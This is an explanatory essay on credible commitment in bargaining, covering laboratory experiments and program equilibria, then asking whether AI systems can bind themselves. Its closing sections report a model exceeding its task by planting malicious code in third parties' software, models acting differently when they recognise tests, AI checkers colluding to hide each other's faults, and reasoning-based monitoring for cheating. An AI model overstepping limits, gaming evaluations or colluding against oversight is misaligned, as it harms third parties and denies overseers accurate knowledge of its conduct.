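The 36 students in this version played 25 rounds with changing partners and roles. Incumbents paid early 42% of the time. When they did, they had the market to themselves 88% of the time, and the entrant did 2% of the time. But incumbents who had not paid early still had the market to themselves 56% of the time, compared with 12% for entrants. Paying early and entering would have earned incumbents an average of 102.5 points against the choices entrants actually made, compared with 80 for entering without paying early.

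The payment seems to have changed the incumbents' behaviour more than the entrants'. Incumbents who had paid early were significantly more likely to enter, but the effect on the entrants' choices was not statistically significant. However, the incumbents who paid early may have already decided to enter before they paid.

The other 72 students played a version in which the entrant could also pay early, after the incumbent's turn to do so. This version tested Bagwell and Ramey's result, in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (1996), that an entrant able to make a large commitment of its own may drive the incumbent from the market. In the experiment's version of their model, the entrant should win because it has the last chance to show that it means to enter. But incumbents won the market 45% of the time and entrants only 15%. In another 27% of cases, both entered and got nothing.

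Paying early still helped whoever did it. Entrants won the market 12% of the time when neither side had paid and 44% of the time when only they had. For incumbents, the figures were 48% and 69%. Brandts and colleagues think the players shared a belief that whoever goes first is entitled to the market. This would explain why incumbents did better than entrants when neither side had paid, even though both players made their final choices at the same time.

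## Do people in experiments gain by binding themselves?

The players in Barcelona seem to have accepted that whoever went first was entitled to the market. In other laboratory games, people often resist a player who uses the first move to take a large share, even when resisting costs them money. Experimenters can check whether bargainers bind themselves when in theory they should, whether others then give way, and whether the bargainers who bound themselves end up with more.

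### When the follower hits back

The simplest way to commit oneself is to act first. In the capacity example, a leader that sells 30 units earns 450 if the follower settles for selling 15 and earning 225. The leader would earn 400 if both firms sold 20. But if the follower sells 20 when the leader sells 30, the follower loses only 25, while the leader loses 150 and is left with 300. If more than one follower in three did this, the leader would earn more on average by selling 20.

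In a 2001 study, Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann had people play a market game of this type. Followers often punished leaders who tried to exploit the first move. Given how followers behaved, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than is optimal in theory.

The same thing happens in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. The rules allow no second offer, so the proposer is fully committed, and a responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, used a close variant of this game. Player A demanded part of 100 points, and player B saw the demand before making her own. Each got what they had asked for if the demands totalled 100 or less, and otherwise both got nothing. B could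 therefore refuse by asking for more than A had left her. The last column is calculated from the refusal rates.

| A's demand | Bs who refused | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 22% | 51 |
| 70 | 32% | 48 |
| 75 | 35% | 49 |
| 80 | 70% | 24 |

On average, A demanded 60 of the 100 points and earned 48.9, while B earned 34.6. Going first gave A more than B, but still less than half the points. A player who asked for 50, and always got it, would have done about as well as one who asked for 65, 70 or 75.

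One explanation is that people dislike being worse off than others. In a theory that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player's payoff is worth less to her for every point by which the other player is ahead. Suppose B subtracts half a point for each. An offer of 35 leaves A 30 points ahead, so it is worth 20 to B and she accepts. An offer of 20 leaves A 60 points ahead, so it is worth −10 and she prefers nothing. The lowest offer she will accept is 25. Her threat to refuse less is credible without any commitment device, because she would rather get nothing. Her preference therefore works like a commitment, and A may commit to taking 80 without knowing about it.

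### Choosing not to look

Player B is in a weak position because she sees A's demand before she has to respond. She would be safer if A knew she could not see it, just as a person nobody can reach is safe from a racketeer. A could no longer count on her to accept whatever he left. Both would have to guess what the other would ask for, and half each is the obvious guess.

Poulsen and Roos tested whether people would work this out. They recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen in 2006 and had them play 15 rounds with changing partners. A hundred points were worth 20 Danish kroner, about $3.60. Participants earned about $31 on average, including a fee for turning up. In one group of 72, B decided before each round whether to see A's demand, and A learned B's decision before making the demand.

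Fewer than 40% of Bs chose not to look in the first round, but more than 85% did by the end. Bs who had earned more in earlier rounds by not looking were more likely to do it again, so at least part of the increase came from learning. Once A knew that B would not look, both players nearly always asked for 50.

| | A's average gain | B's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always sees the demand (separate group) | 48.9 | 34.6 | 83.5 |
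| B chooses to look, and A knows | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| B chooses not to look, and A knows | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| B chooses not to look, and A doesn't know | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |

Compared with the group in which B always saw the demand, Bs who chose not to look gained 11.7 points, while their opponents lost only 2.8. The rest of their gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. This comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of not looking, because Bs tended to look in the early rounds, when everyone was less experienced. But even counting the rounds in which they looked, Bs who had the option averaged about 42 points, well above 34.6.

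The last row of the table comes from a separate group of 44 people, in which A never learned what B had decided. B gained nothing by not looking, because A still demanded about 60 and B, unable to see this, usually asked for about half. Most Bs saw the danger of not looking from the start. On average only 18% avoided looking, compared with 71% in the group where A knew B's decision. The participants therefore found it much easier to see that information was useful than to see when it would hurt them.

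This is good evidence that a visible commitment can benefit the player who makes it, but B used it to get an equal share. A commitment to take 80 would have led to refusals like those in the first table, however visible it was.

People are slower to take the initiative in more complicated games. In a 2006 experiment by Miguel Fonseca, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann, each of two sellers could produce early or wait. Producing early was the better choice whatever the other seller did, yet a substantial proportion waited, and that proportion fell very slowly. Fonseca (2019) writes that experiments had still not supported the theory that market leaders emerge when firms can choose when to move. Poulsen and Roos think their game was easier to learn because a player only had to notice that the second mover could be exploited, while a seller must also work out how both sellers' output affects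 profits. Some sellers may also have waited because they disliked unequal outcomes or wanted to see what the other did before deciding.

### Imitating a machine

According to Abreu and Gul's theory, a bargainer can also gain from seeming unable to concede. The theory is difficult to test with ordinary data because nobody knows how many obstinate people there are or what they demand. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, solved this by adding computer players that made a fixed demand and never gave way. The human participants knew they might be facing one.

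Many participants copied the machines' demands, as the theory predicts. Others opened by asking only for what an obstinate opponent would leave them. But participants made aggressive demands too often and held out too long before agreeing. Wars of attrition are wasteful even in the theory, and starting too many of them and staying in too long wastes even more.

An outside option should make imitation less attractive, because an opponent who can leave doesn't have to wait to find out whether he is facing a machine. In the laboratory, outside options reduced imitation and led to earlier deals, but only when participants agreed on which demands signalled obstinacy. Participants with an outside option also walked out too often, so they wasted as much as those without one.

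### Can one error in a hundred ruin a commitment?

In Copenhagen, A either knew for certain that B would not look or knew nothing about it. Real observers usually know something but are not certain. For such cases, Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even a slight chance that the second player will misread what the first has done.

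The reasoning is easiest to follow in the game that Huck and Müller designed to test it (*Perfect versus imperfect observability*, 1998). The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower gives way | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is tough** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is modest** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader does better by being modest whatever the follower does. The follower therefore holds firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader goes first and the follower sees the choice perfectly, the leader should be tough. The follower will then give way, because doing so earns the follower 2.40 instead of 0.80, and the leader gets 4.80.

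Suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's choice, and that 1% of reports are wrong. If the follower is sure that the leader will be tough, he will assume that any report of modesty is wrong and give way. But a leader who knows this can be modest and get 6.40 instead of 4.80, so always being tough cannot be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the leader is modest and the follower ignores the report and holds firm. The leader gets 3.20, the same as if the follower had seen nothing. The same argument works if one report in a million is wrong.

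Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out random choices. Suppose the leader is tough 99% of the time. A report that he is modest is then as likely to be wrong (0.99 × 0.01) as right (0.01 × 0.99). After such a report, the follower expects 2.80 marks whether he gives way or holds firm, so he is willing to choose at random. If he gives way about 49% of the time, the leader expects about 4.78 marks whether he is tough or modest. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the leader loses only 0.02 marks because of the error.

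A third equilibrium, also with random choices, lies close to the modest outcome, so choosing among the three requires a further criterion. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed one that selects the equilibrium best for the leader. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, instead studied where players would end up if they adjusted their behaviour gradually. Almost all of the wide variety of learning processes they tried could lead to the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

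### The envelopes in Berlin

Huck and Müller had 142 people play this game at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. In the versions with errors, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside, decided, and only then opened the envelope. Nobody played the same opponent twice, and participants took home about 25 marks on average. The last column is calculated from how often each outcome occurred.

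| Wrong reports | Tough leaders, first round | Tough leaders, last round | Leader's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.21 |
| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4.37 |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.18 |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 4.18 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, leaders would have earned 3.20 marks. They earned about a mark more in every version, and errors in the reports hardly reduced their earnings. Followers believed what they read on the envelope. When they read that the leader was tough, they held firm in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), and leaders learned to rely on this. Followers who knew for certain that the leader was tough held firm slightly more often, in 10.4% of cases.

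In the first round, though, only 35% of leaders in the five-round version were tough when the error rate was 10%, compared with 75% when there were no errors. Leaders became bolder only after seeing how followers behaved. Someone with a single chance to commit himself has no earlier rounds to learn from, so he may act more like these first-round players and hold back if he thinks the other side could misread him.

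Tough play did not become more common when the follower saw everything. Huck and Müller suspect that these leaders understood the game after two rounds, got bored and tried something different, although some may have wanted to even out the payoffs. The design may also partly explain the low rate of punishment. Huck and Müller chose payoffs that never give both players the same amount, to keep fairness from being a main influence. The follower also has to give up 1.60 to take 3.20 from a tough leader, whereas in the market example giving up 25 took away 150. Huck and Müller thought that with more than two choices, behaviour might settle between Bagwell's prediction and the leader's best outcome.

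The follower may also have to pay to see what the leader has done, for example by hiring an inspector, which leads to the same difficulty. A follower who is sure the leader will be tough has no reason to pay, and a leader who knows nobody is looking has no reason to be tough. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games even a small cost of looking leaves the leader no better off than if looking were impossible. The advantage returns if players sometimes make mistakes, probably because the follower then has something to learn by looking. Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested this with real players in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. Leaders largely kept their advantage when looking was cheap but lost it when looking was expensive.

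Tiny errors therefore seem to matter little in practice, because people are less suspicious than the theory assumes. The bigger risk for a bargainer is that the other side won't bother to look.

### Students and small stakes

Most of these players were students, and little was at stake in any one round. In Copenhagen, a player who refused 20 points gave up about 72 cents so that a greedy opponent got nothing. A company that refused 20% of a large contract would give up far more money, so refusals may be rarer when the sums are large. Players in these games could lose at most a few dollars in gains, whereas a clash of commitments can end in a strike or a war. The surveys on automated nuclear threats described a catastrophe, but participants lost nothing if they misjudged it.

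The experimenters also handled the hardest part of committing, which is making the commitment binding and visible to the other side. A participant in Copenhagen who chose not to look could not change her mind, and the software told her opponent what she had chosen. Players did not need a third party to hold a bet, so there was no one to buy off. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to binding commitments than of whether people can make them.

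Governments and companies also usually decide in groups. Earlier experiments with games played once had found that groups came closer than individuals to what game theory predicts, which might suggest that experiments on students playing alone understate how well the tactic works. Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, compared groups with individuals in a market where one seller moves first. The two behaved much alike when the market ran only once, but groups were further than individuals from the theoretical prediction when the same sellers met repeatedly.

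## Does burning money in public change what others expect?

In the Copenhagen experiment, a player who chose not to look at her opponent's demand could no longer respond to it, but someone who publicly destroys some of his own money keeps all his options. Game theorists call this burning money, as they do any visible sacrifice that lowers the payoff from each of one's later choices by the same amount.

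Schelling's house buyer forfeits $5,000 only if he pays more than $16,000, so his bet changes which prices he would accept. If he burned $5,000 before the talks instead, he would still rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Burning the money can help him only by changing what the seller expects him to do. In Fearon's account of sunk costs, spending on an army reveals how much a government values an island. In most of the games below, however, the players already know each other's payoffs, so a sacrifice can reveal only what a player plans to do.

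### How an unused option can win

Suppose two players choose A or B at the same time, and gain only if they choose alike. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

This game is known as the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. "Both A" and "both B" are equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. Now suppose that Player 1 can burn 1 unit before the game, while Player 2 watches. Eric van Damme analysed an example of this kind in 1989. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, reached the same idea independently and proved a general result. The argument has four steps:

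1. Player 1 can secure an average of ¾ without burning anything. If she chooses at random and picks A a quarter of the time, she expects ¼ × 3 if Player 2 chooses A and ¾ × 1 if he chooses B.
2. If she burns 1 and then chooses B, she gets at most 0, so she would never do this. When Player 2 sees her burn the money, he expects her to choose A, and he chooses A too because 1 is better than nothing.
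3. Burning the money is therefore worth 3 − 1 = 2 to her.
4. If she keeps the money and chooses B, she gets at most 1, which is less than 2. So Player 2 expects A even if she burns nothing, and she gets 3.

Having the option to burn money is enough to get Player 1 her best outcome, even though she doesn't burn any. This is an example of forward induction, which means inferring what a player will do next from the options she has already given up.

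The argument works only for amounts between ¼ and 2. If the only amount she could burn were 0.2, she might still get 0.8 by choosing B afterwards, so Player 2 could not rule out that choice. If it were 2.1, burning it would still indicate that she would choose A, but she would get just 0.9, so she might sensibly keep the money and choose B.

In some games, no single amount is enough to make burning money work as a signal. Ben-Porath and Dekel give an example in which "both A" is worth 90 to each player and "both B" is worth 72. Player 1 can secure 40 without burning anything, so she must burn at least 32 to rule out B. Even if both players then choose A, she ends up with at most 58, which is less than the 72 she might get if she kept the money and both chose B.

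She can solve this if she has a choice of amounts to burn, such as 33 and 16. Burning 33 and choosing B would give her at most 39, so if she burns 33, Player 2 can infer that she will choose A, which gives her 57. Burning 16 and choosing B would give her at most 56, so Player 2 can infer A from that too, and she gets 74. Keeping the money and choosing B would give her at most 72, so Player 2 can rule that out as well. But the players have to follow an even longer argument.

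### Objections to the argument

Each step requires the players to know more about each other's reasoning. In step 2, Player 2 must believe that Player 1 is rational. In step 3, Player 1 must believe that Player 2 believes this, and in step 4, Player 2 must believe that Player 1 holds that belief about him. If he doubts it, he has no reason to expect A when she keeps her money. He may even conclude that she is ready to settle for B, because she would have burned the money if she meant to choose A.

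The conclusion also undermines the first inference. If Player 1 can get 3 without burning anything, burning money is a mistake, because it leaves her with at most 2. Yet the first inference assumes that burning is a rational player's deliberate choice. If Player 2 has accepted the whole argument and then sees her burn the money, he could reasonably decide that she is confused and might do anything.

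Using forward induction, Player 2 looks for a plan that would make Player 1's move sensible. If he uses backward induction instead, he treats a surprising move as a slip that she is unlikely to repeat, and considers only the choices that remain. The remaining game is the original one with 1 unit subtracted from all of Player 1's payoffs, so "both A" and "both B" are still equilibria.

Ben-Porath and Dekel focused more on who has the chance to burn money. If only Player 2 could do it, the same four steps would give him the 3. If the players take turns, the one who goes last is stronger, because he can restart the argument after seeing what the other did. If they decide simultaneously, the argument may not determine the outcome, even when both want the same one. In one of their games, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 6 if neither does. Both may burn 1.5 and then fail to cooperate, leaving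 each with 4.5, because each expected cooperation only if he alone burned money.

Giving up a sure payoff has the same weakness. Suppose Player 1 can take 2 or play a game in which "both A" pays her 5 and "both B" pays her 1. If she turns down the 2, she must be aiming for the 5. But if Player 2 can burn money afterwards, he can use the same argument to get "both B", so she should take the 2. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling a future action is at best problematic when the other side can reply with its own signal. Signalling a fact, such as how much a government values its island, is safer because a rival can't change that fact by burning money.

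They also mention Ariel Rubinstein's objection that people do not see some costly signals, including burned money, as relevant to the game.

### Giving up a sure payoff

Early experiments tested the simpler case in which a player can give up a sure payoff. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993) used a game that paid one player 600 and the other 200 if they coordinated. With no outside option, players chose the action that favored them about two-thirds of the time. If two players do this independently, they coordinate only 44% of the time.

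Now suppose one player can first take a sure 300 instead of playing. If she turns it down, she should be aiming for 600, so the other player should give way. This reasoning is called forward induction. Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for it, although the outside option changed how people played. They concluded that the option also singled out one player, which gave both an obvious way to coordinate. Describing one player as having moved first can have the same effect, even if the other cannot see what she chose.

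*Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) summarizes other early results. Players with an outside option gained from having it, but they often took it when, in theory, they should have turned it down. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt found in 1995 that people followed forward induction only in simple games, where it just requires ruling out choices that are plainly worse than another. In 1996, Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer raised the possibility that people who have paid to play simply avoid choices that would leave them with a loss. If others expect this, a payment can change what they do even if nobody reads it as a signal.

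In *Forward induction*, Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) asked players to explain their thinking in a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many explanations showed an excellent understanding of forward induction, and the players who gave them were more likely to act as the theory predicts than players who gave other explanations, such as that the first mover has the advantage. A small fraction of players understood the argument but were not confident that others would.

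### Burning money in the laboratory

In *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, Huck and Müller (2005) tested money burning itself. Players burned money only about 6% of the time. The player with the option to burn gained no advantage when the experimenters presented the whole game as a single payoff table, but she did when they presented it as a sequence of moves. Blume and colleagues count the second result as support for Ben-Porath and Dekel's prediction.

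But Huck and Müller also ran a version in which the first player chose between two identical games. Her choice could not reveal anything, yet she gained a similar advantage. The players therefore seem to have deferred to whoever moved first, as in the Barcelona entry experiment, instead of working through the four steps.

Researchers in Wrocław, Poland, later tried to make the reasoning easier by giving 96 students practice rounds and replacing payoff tables with pictures. Each of two players chose a large or a small set of shapes, and each shape was worth about six cents. Player 1 got 7 shapes if she alone chose the large set, 5 if she alone chose the small one, and 4 if both chose the same set. The experimenters deducted between one and three shapes from her total. In the main version, she could choose to lose one more shape before the game. In a control version, she chose between the same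 options without knowing which one would cost her the extra shape.

Players deliberately gave up the shape in 37.5% of rounds. They then had the large set to themselves 38% of the time, compared with 12% when they kept the shape. Losing it by accident had a much weaker effect, so moving first cannot explain the whole difference. Eye tracking of some participants showed that Player 2 checked in 62.5% of rounds whether Player 1 had given up a shape when Player 1 could do so deliberately, but in only 14% when any loss was accidental.

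The sacrifice changed what people did, but it does not seem to have left the players who made it better off. Before deductions, a player who kept the shape averaged about 4.85 shapes. A player who gave it up averaged at most 5.76, assuming that she alone got the small set every time she failed to get the large one. Her gain was therefore at most 0.91 shapes, less than the 1 shape she gave up.

There was little sign that Player 1 gained from having the option and not using it. She had the large set to herself slightly more often when she kept the shape deliberately (12% of rounds) than when she kept it by accident (8%), but her average before deductions was almost the same. Player 2 had the large set to himself in 50% of rounds when she deliberately kept the shape, compared with 41% in earlier rounds without the option. Some players may have thought that keeping the shape meant she would give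 way.

### Messages that nobody sends

Blume and colleagues found much stronger effects from an unused option, using a game in which both players wanted the same outcome. They had 250 people in Pittsburgh play 40 rounds with changing partners. Choosing 1 earned a player 800 units whatever the other did, while choosing 2 earned 1,000 if the other player also chose 2 and nothing otherwise. In most versions, each player could first send the message "1" or "2", sometimes at a cost.

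If a message costs 100, a player has reason to send "2" only if she expects both players to choose 2, because she then gets 900 instead of the 800 she would get by staying silent and choosing 1. Suppose that players usually stay silent and choose 1. Forward induction rules out this pattern, because any player could break it by paying to send "2". Forward induction does not rule out staying silent and choosing 2, because nobody could do better by paying for a message. If a message costs 300, its sender gets at most 700, so nobody has reason to send one, and players learn nothing from each other's silence.

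| Cost of a message | Players who sent "2" | Players who chose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

When sending a message cost 10 or 100, most players stayed silent and chose 2, as forward induction predicts. About 80% chose 2 in the first round, so they did not have to learn it from experience. The figure for the version without messages is less certain because it comes from only three groups, one of which settled on 2.

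These players didn't have to persuade anyone to accept a smaller share, because both did best when both chose 2. Senders also named the action they had in mind, whereas a person who burns a banknote leaves others to infer his intention.

### Costly gestures in real bargaining

Ben-Porath and Dekel applied their argument to a wage negotiation. A worker knows whether he is worth 2 or 1 to a firm, but the firm does not. He can buy education, which does not raise his output and costs an able worker half as much as it costs a less able one. The worker and the firm then name wages simultaneously, in steps of 0.1. If the firm offers at least what he asks, it hires him at the wage he asked for. Otherwise, it does not hire him.

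Under forward induction, the less able worker buys no education and gets 0.9, while the able worker buys 1 unit and gets 1.9. The less able worker would gain nothing by copying him, because 1.9 − 1 is also 0.9. The able worker must buy education to prove his ability, but both workers get nearly everything they are worth just because they could have bought more. This result depends on the firm having no costly signal of its own.

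Few real bargainers have that advantage. Suppose a union holds a one-day strike before wage talks. The members have lost a day's pay, but they are as willing as before to accept $1.60 instead of $2. For the strike to show that they intend to hold out for $2, the employer must think they would not have given up the pay otherwise. The employer may instead conclude that they were expressing frustration, or may close the plant for a day in response. The strike is more likely to help the union if it reveals a fact, such as how many members will walk out, because the employer cannot change that fact with a gesture of its own.

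If a bargainer can arrange to lose money only if he concedes, as Schelling's buyer does with his bet, that is usually better than burning it. The seller only has to see that the buyer would lose the bet by paying more. Burned money is gone whatever happens, and it helps the buyer only if the seller draws the right conclusion from it.

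## Can an AI system bind itself credibly?

Schelling's house buyer needed someone to take his bet, a court to enforce it and a seller who could check that it existed. A commitment made through a computer program might require less. The programmer can fix the decision rule before a negotiation begins, and the program will apply it even when another choice would produce a better outcome, as an automatic launch system would. The programmer can also show the other side an exact copy of the rule. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) traces these possibilities to John von Neumann, who explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

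An AI system that can write software could also hand the negotiation to a simpler program. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of "subagents" bound to instructions that others can audit. Such a subagent is like the buyer's agent whose board has authorized him to pay at most $16,000, except that the seller can read the instructions herself.

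### Which kinds of commitment help?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) classifies commitments in three ways. A commitment can be hard, meaning it removes options, or soft, meaning it changes incentives, for example through a penalty. It can be unilateral, made by one party alone, or multilateral, like a legal contract that takes effect only when several parties consent. It can also be unconditional or conditional. For example, some American states have promised to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president, but only once enough other states have promised the same.

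Conditions matter most in a prisoner's dilemma such as this one, where A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A binds itself to cooperate whatever B does, B defects and gets 5, while A gets nothing. If A instead binds itself to cooperate only when B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues think conditional commitments are usually much harder for a single party to make, probably because it has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

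### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz showed how software could make such a commitment. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses an action. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs therefore cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the original program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The players need no second round or court, although somebody must run the programs and carry out their choices. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) credits the same program to an earlier author, McAfee.

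Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that any outcome giving every player at least its security level can result from some program equilibrium. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, which here is 1. The outcome can be lopsided. Suppose the programs specify that B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60% of the time. A then averages 3.8 and B 1.8. B has no reason to submit a different program, because that would leave it with at most 1. The players therefore still have to settle which programs to submit, and each prefers a different equilibrium. Both submitting "always defect" is also an equilibrium.

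The identical-text program is also fragile. If two companies write programs that behave identically but one names a variable differently, both programs defect and each company gets 1. Oesterheld (2018) made this criticism in *Robust program equilibrium* and proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain of runs until one run hits the 5% chance and cooperates. That takes about 20 runs on average, and each earlier run then copies the cooperation. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, so it would have done better to cooperate.

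A program can simulate another program without understanding its code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that simulation works against programs that are "not very interpretable". But simulation fails if the other program can tell it from the real game, because that program could then cooperate in the simulation, defect in the game and get a payoff of 5.

Other programs look for a mathematical proof that their counterpart will cooperate with them. One of these, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof up to a fixed length and defects if it finds none. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. They also listed ten open problems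 and described the outcomes of such games as "counterintuitive and poorly understood".

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved one of the open problems and checked their results with proof-checking software. They also studied programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which company built them. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the more the programs could know, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium. Such cooperation is not always good for people. If a company uses one AI system to check another, the two may cooperate by hiding each other's faults.

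### Conditions that go round in circles

Two conditional commitments can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Suppose each shop promises to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's advertisement. Both print $500, so both charge $450, and there is no circularity. In another of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If everyone knows which lawyers are which, both spouses can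 safely hire a flexible one.

Kalai and colleagues proved that in any two-player game, suitable devices can support every outcome that gives both players at least their security level, including some that Tennenholtz's programs could not reach. In one of their games, each player can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. The best equal outcome comes from flipping a fair coin to choose which one fights, which gives each player 5 on average. If the players randomize separately, they will sometimes both fight or both give way, and can average at most about 3.1 each.

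They therefore need a coin toss that neither can rig. Each device could pick 0 or 1 at random, with A fighting if the numbers match and B fighting if they differ. As long as one device picks fairly, the other cannot change the odds. The devices are also voluntary, since either player can ignore them and play the original game. But Kalai and colleagues stress that their devices are mathematical constructs, and they leave open whether anything real could do the same.

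### Revealing a secret on conditions

In these games, the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends the result to players with private information. In its main example, two countries dispute a territory, and Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors in to check, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

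Suppose the territory is worth 1, a war costs each side 0.1, and Country 2 would win 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak. If Country 1 thinks its opponent is probably weak, it offers 0.2, which is what a weak country would expect from a war (0.3 − 0.1). A strong country expects 0.6 from fighting, so it refuses, and Country 1 gets 0.2 from the war. Any deal that gave the strong country between 0.6 and 0.8 would have been better for both. Inspection would prove the strong country's strength and bring an offer of 0.6, but if an attack on the weak point then cost it 0.15, it would end up with 0.45, so it refuses inspection and fights.

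A conditional commitment can prevent this war. Country 2 agrees to reveal everything only if Country 1 has already committed to offer, say, 0.7 to a strong opponent and not to attack the weak point. If Country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it would not need the condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI systems to have similar secrets. A system that shows its code or its whole neural network to prove that it will keep a promise may also show an opponent how to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the abilities in their model as "inaccessible to current systems".

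### The developer can change the system

The programs in these theorems stay fixed once the players submit them, but the developer of a commercial AI system can retrain it, restore an earlier version or replace it. An army that burns its ships has lost them, whereas if an AI system deleted its own ability to accept a share below 60%, its developer could reload the previous day's copy. An opponent would therefore press the developer, who could authorize a concession at any time.

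Developers have good reasons to keep the power to pause, withhold or shut down their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) reports that the company has also told two members of Congress that it is developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Whether an AI system can keep a promise about next month therefore depends on what its developer does in the meantime.

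### Nobody can prove what a large model will do

Anyone who reads Tennenholtz's two-line program can tell what it will do. A large language model's behaviour, by contrast, depends on billions of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can yet prove from these weights that the model will never accept less than a certain price in an open-ended negotiation.

Telling a model to hold firm does not bind it either. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated targets. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked third parties outside its task by planting malicious code in software they used. Its written reasoning often showed that it recognized the limits of the task. It exceeded those limits much less often when the researchers stated them more explicitly.

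An outsider can test a model rather than prove how it will behave. To be 95% confident that it breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. But the result applies only to situations like those in the test. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently outside it, which is the same weakness that defeats Oesterheld's program. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

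### Which system is running?

Even if somebody proved how a particular model would behave, the other side would still need to know that it was negotiating with that model. Most people use large models over the internet and see only the replies. The company running the model could change it, its instructions or the software around it without telling them.

A company can also run many copies of an AI system. One copy may be bound to refuse any price above $16,000 while another has no such limit and can make a second offer. Checking the first copy helps the seller only if she also knows that no other copy can buy the house.

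### Stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a negotiator might hope to learn from it whether a model intends to hold firm. OpenAI uses this reasoning to monitor its models, and notes that a model is easier to catch cheating when it writes down its intention to cheat.

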